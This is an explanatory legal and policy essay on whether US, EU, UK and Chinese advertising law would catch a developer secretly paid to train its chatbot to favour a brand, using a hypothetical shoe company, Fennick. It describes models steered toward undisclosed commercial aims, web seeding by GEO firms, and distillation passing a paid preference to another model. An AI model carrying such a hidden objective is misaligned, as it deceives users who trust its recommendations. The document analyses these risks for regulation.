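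FTC staff wrote to search companies again in 2013 because labels had become harder to notice. They argued that consumers expect ordinary results to be ranked by relevance, not payment. For voice search, where a coloured box can't mark an advertisement, they recommended an audible disclosure. A conversational answer is therefore not exempt just because it has no obvious place for a label.

The closest enforcement case involved LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. It told visitors that its rankings were objective and that payments did not affect them. In 2020 the FTC alleged that the site sold positions in its tables to the highest bidders. Its operators agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting the rankings.

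A chatbot company that took money to recommend Fennick while promising independence would be doing much the same thing as LendEDU, but it would be harder to prove. LendEDU sold specific positions in its tables, so investigators could match a payment to a rank. Training paid for by Fennick would change billions of model weights by tiny amounts, so the evidence would have to come from a contract, a training log or an employee.

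The penalty might also be small. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover consumers' money under the provision it had most often used to do so. The FTC can still obtain an order to stop the practice, and fine a company that breaks the order. It can also seek penalties under specific rules, such as its 2024 rule on fake reviews, but that rule would not obviously cover a genuine recommendation presented as the model's own.

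### What payola rules would add

American broadcasting law deals more directly with payments hidden inside a supply chain. In the 1950s there were scandals over "payola", the practice of record companies paying disc jockeys to play their songs, and Congress tightened the rules in response. When a station broadcasts paid material, it must announce that someone paid for it and who that was. The rule covers money, services and anything else of value, whether given directly or indirectly.

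A disc jockey who accepts money to play a song must tell the station, and so must the record company that pays. If the money goes to an outside producer, each party in the chain must pass the information on until it reaches the station. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The station must also use reasonable diligence to find out about such payments.

Applied to training, such a rule would require a bribed contractor to tell the data supplier, the supplier to tell the developer, and the developer to tell the public, and it would punish a contractor who kept quiet. But the payola rules apply to broadcasters, not chatbots, and they assume that a song airs at a definite moment. A fine-tuning example is never broadcast, and its effect may appear in millions of different answers, long after Fennick has stopped paying.

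### The FTC's 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that deals directly with training a model towards hidden aims. The notice, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), describes it as an application of the existing ban on deception. The idea came from Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, as the FTC (2026) acknowledged in its announcement.

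Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* explains why a company is likely to be deceiving consumers if it deliberately steers an AI system's output towards a different goal from the one they gave it, without telling them. AI companies market their products as giving the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers believe them and, by one developer's figures, accept more than 90% of outputs without checking. They therefore expect the system to pursue the goal they gave it.

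In the FTC's view, the deception would be material because people choose between AI systems based on these claims. They might pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on worse answers because of the developer's "hidden agenda", a phrase quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026).

This theory applies to decisions about design, not to ordinary mistakes. A chatbot that invents a shoe because of its technical limits would not be breaking the law under it, and presumably neither would one that favours Nike because web content is favourable to Nike.

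#### Does it cover commercial aims?

The wording of the FTC's draft policy covers paid placement in model weights, although its examples concern other kinds of steering. Its central passage, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), concerns steering towards "unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. The objective need not be political. The draft also applies whether a company is "motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else", as quoted by Szóka and colleagues. A secret deal to favour Fennick would give a model an unexpected objective for profit.

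Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2026), also summarises the draft's target as undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Yet the FTC's announcement mentions only ideological aims, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for comments on the subversion of AI "for ideological ends". The best-known example in the draft is a model trained to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. Other examples concern equity and Colorado's law on AI and discrimination. None of the summaries or comments gives an example of a sponsor paying for a recommendation.

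So the draft would support a case against Fennick's developer, but it doesn't indicate that the agency is looking for one. The older guidance on search engines and endorsements is in some ways more useful. According to ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the draft's test is whether the developer deliberately made its answers worse to serve some other aim. If Fennick's shoe is as good as its rivals, the developer could argue that its answers aren't worse, but it would still have to disclose the payment under the Endorsement Guides.

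#### How prominent must the disclosure be?

A developer can avoid deceiving users by changing what they expect. According to the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the draft doesn't allow a disclaimer to be hidden in the terms of service, and a notice shown once and then left only in the fine print is unlikely to be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice has to be.

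The content of the disclosure matters as well. The opening paragraph reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls for the company to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those consumers asked for. A statement like "Fennick paid us to train this model to recommend its shoes" would be clear, but few developers would want to publish it. A more general one, such as "Our answers may reflect commercial partnerships", would probably be too vague. Steptoe points out that the FTC gives little practical guidance on what would be adequate.

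PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) compares this standard to the one advertisers know from influencer posts and paid testimonials, where a disclosure does not count if a reasonable person would miss it. The standard might not help the runner, since labels have done little to protect people in experiments with persuasive chatbots.

#### The main objections

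Most critics attack the idea that the government can judge whether an AI system is accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that developers have to make choices at every stage of training, so the FTC has no unaltered model to use for comparison. They liken the proposal to a government agency ordering newspapers to report without undisclosed ideology or carry a warning. They consider it unconstitutional censorship and want the FTC to withdraw it.

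To make the technical argument, ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while the other two added Henry Ford. None of the lists is wrong, and a regulator would struggle to tell which developer had steered its model away from the best answer.

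This is a serious problem for a rule against ideological bias, but much less of one for a rule against secret payments. The FTC would have to decide whether Fennick gave the developer something in return for favourable training, a factual question that doesn't require judging which running shoe is best. Sayyed's proposed revision would limit the policy to objectively verifiable claims and omissions, and a payment meets that condition.

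Disclosure requirements for paid recommendations are also easier to defend constitutionally, because American courts give commercial speech less protection than other speech. Szóka and colleagues explain that an economic motive is necessary, though not sufficient, to make speech commercial. In the case they cite, the Supreme Court relied on a combination of features: the pamphlets were advertisements, referred to a specific product and had an economic motive. The chatbot's recommendation has the last two. A developer would dispute that it was an advertisement, and the secrecy of the payment makes it difficult to see that it was one.

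The government can also more easily require companies to disclose facts in advertising than to state opinions. Sayyed warns that the FTC would have difficulty requiring a company to describe its own design choices as ideological. A statement that Fennick paid is purely factual, so this objection to requiring it is weak.

He also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. The draft exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce legally unprotected content, without showing that consumers expect either. He argues that if hidden steering is deceptive, the same rule should apply whatever the aim. Such a neutral rule would cover commercial aims more clearly than the draft does.

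In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), civil rights groups led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. The media campaign group Free Press (2026) found no plausible account of how training a model on historical injustices would deceive customers. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD objects instead that the draft concentrates on manipulation by AI companies themselves. That focus matters for web seeding, where Fennick can influence a chatbot without its developer's help.

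#### Has the FTC made it final?

The Federal Register's record of 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed, still listed the statement as proposed. Adopting it would have a limited effect. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The proposed statement explains how the FTC intends to use a law that already applies, so a developer can't safely sell placement while waiting for a final version.

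The draft also claims that Section 5 overrides state laws that would force a company to deceive its customers. Even if courts accepted this, a state law requiring developers to disclose payments should still stand, because developers can obey it without deceiving anyone.

### Europe's rules on paid rankings

Point 11a of Annex I to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, added in 2019, comes close to covering the runner's case. It bans showing search results without clearly disclosing advertising or "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking of products". Practices listed in Annex I are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they changed anybody's decision.

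The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology produces it, so a preference in the weights is in principle no different from a bid in an auction. Indirect payment also counts. The recitals to the 2019 changes mention sellers who accept extra obligations or pay a higher commission in return for a better position, but exclude ordinary listing fees, which buy no particular rank.

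A developer could still argue that a conversational answer is not a set of search results. This sounds weak if the chatbot lists five shoes in order, but stronger if it suggests one shoe while giving advice about knee pain. The developer might also argue that Fennick paid for data rather than for a higher ranking. If the contract only licensed Fennick's product pages, a regulator would need other evidence that both sides expected the chatbot to recommend Fennick's products more favourably.

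Point 11 of the same list bans paid promotion in "editorial content in the media" unless the payment is clear to consumers. Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is editorial content, but the EU's Court of Justice has already interpreted payment broadly. In 2021, it ruled on a dispute between two German fashion retailers, both called Peek & Cloppenburg, one of which had given a magazine free photographs. The court held that payment can be anything with a monetary value, provided that it has a definite link to the content. A discount on computing chips could presumably count too.

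If neither point applies, a regulator can still use the directive's general ban on hiding commercial intent. It would then have to show that the omission was likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This requirement is much closer to the American test.

Newer EU laws on digital services and AI add surprisingly little:

| Provision | What it requires or bans | Why it may miss the runner's case |
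|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms must mark each advertisement and say on whose behalf it appears and who paid | It covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, and information shown in return for payment to promote it; a private answer from a chatbot may be neither |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | The wrong running shoe is unlikely to cause significant harm, though the wrong medicine could |
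| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and developers must mark synthetic content | The runner learns that a machine wrote the answer, but not that Fennick paid |

A chatbot with a search function could count as an online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but Article 26 applies only to online platforms. Very large search engines must separately keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. Fennick's examples would not appear in that archive unless the developer treated them as advertisements.

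The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. The influencer rules would be the natural place to address paid recommendations by software, and the drafters could settle the matter by adding AI-generated recommendations to point 11a.

The United Kingdom left the EU before point 11a took effect, and has its own list of banned practices in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The list includes undisclosed paid editorial content and fake reviews, and the Act also covers hidden commercial intent in general. The larger difference is in enforcement. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to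 court.

### China and the companies that seed the web

China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognise an advertisement as one. The internet advertising rules in force since May 2023 apply this to paid search rankings, which the publisher must mark and keep distinct from natural results. They also cover posts presented as general knowledge, personal experience or product reviews with a link to buy the product.

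Fennick's deal with a developer would resemble a paid ranking, so the principle seems to apply. But the rule, like Europe's, was written for a list of results in which some places are for sale. The developer would find it harder to label a tendency in the model than a paid place in a list.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) has received far more official attention than training has, especially since CCTV reported on the invented Apollo-9 wristband in March 2026. Officials could object to most of what the broadcast showed under existing law. Fake expert reviews and invented customer feedback can be false advertising whether a person or a chatbot reads them. The seller, the GEO firm and the accounts that post the articles may all be responsible.

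An advertisement that consumers can't recognise as one carries a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about the price of three of the most expensive three-month GEO subscriptions that China Media Project found. The fine for false advertising is normally three to five times the advertising fee, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the fee is unknown or suspiciously low. An accurate article that hides its sponsor is therefore a much smaller risk for Fennick than an invented one.

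Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Like the labels required by the EU's Article 50, these show that AI produced an article but not who paid for it. As with the FTC's draft, the official interest is partly political.

### Who would know about the payment?

All these duties depend on somebody finding out about the payment. An unlabelled banner gives a regulator most of the evidence, but a recommendation for the Glide 3 in a model's answer gives almost none. Even a careful audit of the model can show only that its preference changed, not that anyone paid for the change.

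In the United States, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports without first accusing them of anything. According to PPC Land, it sent such orders to seven chatbot companies in 2025, mainly about children's safety but also about how they make money. Sayyed suggests using the same power to find out whether hidden steering occurs. The FTC could send Senator Markey's questions about paid training to every large developer, and lying in reply could be a crime.

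The agency has also become more willing to investigate AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that it has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over security incidents. Ferguson said in September 2026 that audit trails show what an AI agent actually did. The investigation does not concern advertising, but a log of who approved each change to the training data would be just as useful in a case about paid placement.

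Larger fines can make up for poor odds of discovery only to a point. To deter a deal, the fine *F* has to satisfy

$$p \times F > G$$

where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *G* is the gain. On the earlier invented figures, Fennick's deal was worth $140,000 a month, or $1.68 million a year. If one such deal in 20 came to light, the fine would have to exceed $33.6 million. Under EU rules for coordinated cross-border cases, national authorities must be able to fine a company at least 4% of its turnover in the countries concerned. That would be enough for a developer with more than $840 million of turnover there. In the United States, a first offence might bring only an order to stop, which would not deter a developer at any odds.

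### When several companies stand in between

Many people use a model through another company's app. Suppose a small firm called RunRight sells an app with "independent shoe advice", using a model it rents from Fennick's developer. RunRight received no money for the paid placement and doesn't know about it. Its advertising is still false, and the FTC could order it to stop because Section 5 doesn't require intent. The developer has made no promise to the runner using the app and may never have dealt with her.

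Both companies would have to explain their conduct, but the developer is the obvious target because only it knew about the payment. The FTC has been reluctant to blame toolmakers for what others do with their tools. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, after Ferguson argued that customers' misuse did not make the toolmaker liable. Fennick's case is different because the developer itself created the hidden preference. Ferguson has also insisted that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do, and that Congress should see whether existing law works before writing new rules.

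The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build on those models, including information on where the training data came from. The documentation doesn't have to cover payments for favouring a brand. RunRight could ask for a contractual promise that nobody had paid to influence the model, and sue if it proved false. A small customer may have little power to insist on such a promise.

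Distillation could carry a paid placement into another developer's model. In the experiments with the invented company Gibble, a student model learned to promote the company from a teacher's answers. If a second developer trained its model on answers from Fennick's developer, that model could end up recommending the shoe too. The second developer would have received no payment and signed no contract, and it would not know there was anything to disclose unless somebody told it.

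Shopping agents raise a different problem because one program may make the recommendation to another. RunRight's agent could choose the Glide 3 and buy it before the runner sees any answer. A disclosure to the agent would not inform her, and the agents tested so far choose labelled products less often. The law is usually based on what a reasonable consumer understands, so the runner should see the disclosure before the purchase or when she gives the agent permission to buy.

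### When the author is hidden from the developer

Fennick can bypass the developer by paying a GEO firm to publish favourable articles. The developer then receives nothing and may be unable to tell these articles from honest ones. Under the Endorsement Guides, the duty to disclose falls on Fennick, the firm and anyone paid to write as an independent reviewer. If the firm invents customer reviews, it may also break the FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews, which allows fines for a first offence.

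Even if Fennick properly discloses its sponsorship on the article, a runner who gets the message through a chatbot may never see the disclosure. A chatbot can drop a "Sponsored" label when it summarizes a page, and pretraining mixes the page with millions of others. The rules are written for publishers who control how their advertisements appear, but nobody controls how the message appears in a model's answers.

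A developer could reasonably be expected to keep a label it can see, at least when the chatbot retrieves the labeled page while answering. No developer could comply with a rule that made it responsible for every hidden sponsor on the web. The payola rules suggest a middle course, in which the developer would have to make reasonable inquiries of its suppliers and act on what it learns.

### Which remedy would fit?

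Several proposals go beyond labels. In *Advertising is coming to AI. It's going to be a disaster*, Daniel Barcay wants companies to reveal what signals they optimise their systems for. This would suit training better than labelling each answer, because the same reward instructions can affect every answer. It would work only if the description were specific, because a developer could truthfully say "We reward helpful answers" even if its raters had learned to find Fennick helpful.

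Deakin University's *Why ads in AI were always likely* (2026) suggests that Australia require transparency, ban political advertising and advertising that harms health, and punish serious breaches with penalties as severe as a shutdown. It also recommends publicly funded, ad-free models such as Switzerland's Apertus. These would give people an alternative to commercial chatbots, although web seeding could still influence them.

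ZwillGen would rather the FTC keep its usual practice of asking companies for evidence behind their claims. A developer that promised independent recommendations would then need to have checked that nobody had paid for them. This approach needs no new law, but it gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

The choices look like this for Fennick's deal:

| Remedy | What the runner would learn | Main weakness |
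|---|---|---|
| Label on each affected answer | That Fennick paid | The developer can't tell which answers the payment changed, so it has to label every mention of Fennick |
| Notice in every conversation about shoes | That Fennick paid to influence the training | People may stop noticing it |
| Published training objectives | What the developer says it rewards | Vague wording can hide a sponsor |
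| Evidence for claims of independence | Nothing directly; false claims become riskier | A developer can avoid making claims |
| Duty to report payments along the supply chain | That somebody paid, if everyone reports honestly | A briber and a bribed contractor both have reasons to keep quiet |
| Ban on paid placement in weights | Nothing, because the payment would be illegal | A regulator still has to find the payment |

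A ban has a clear advantage over a label because a developer that can't take the money doesn't have to decide which recommendations the money caused. A workable ban would apply to payments made in return for favourable treatment, as point 11a does for rankings. It should not stop a developer from paying for honest reviews as training data, or from licensing a newspaper's archive, merely because some brands do well in them.

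In the United States, courts would probably accept a ban on secret payments more readily than a ban on payments the developer had disclosed, since misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. Congress might therefore do better to require disclosure and make hiding a payment an offence for both payer and recipient, as it did with payola. That would give Fennick's marketing manager, the developer's data team and any contractor in between a personal reason to refuse a secret deal.
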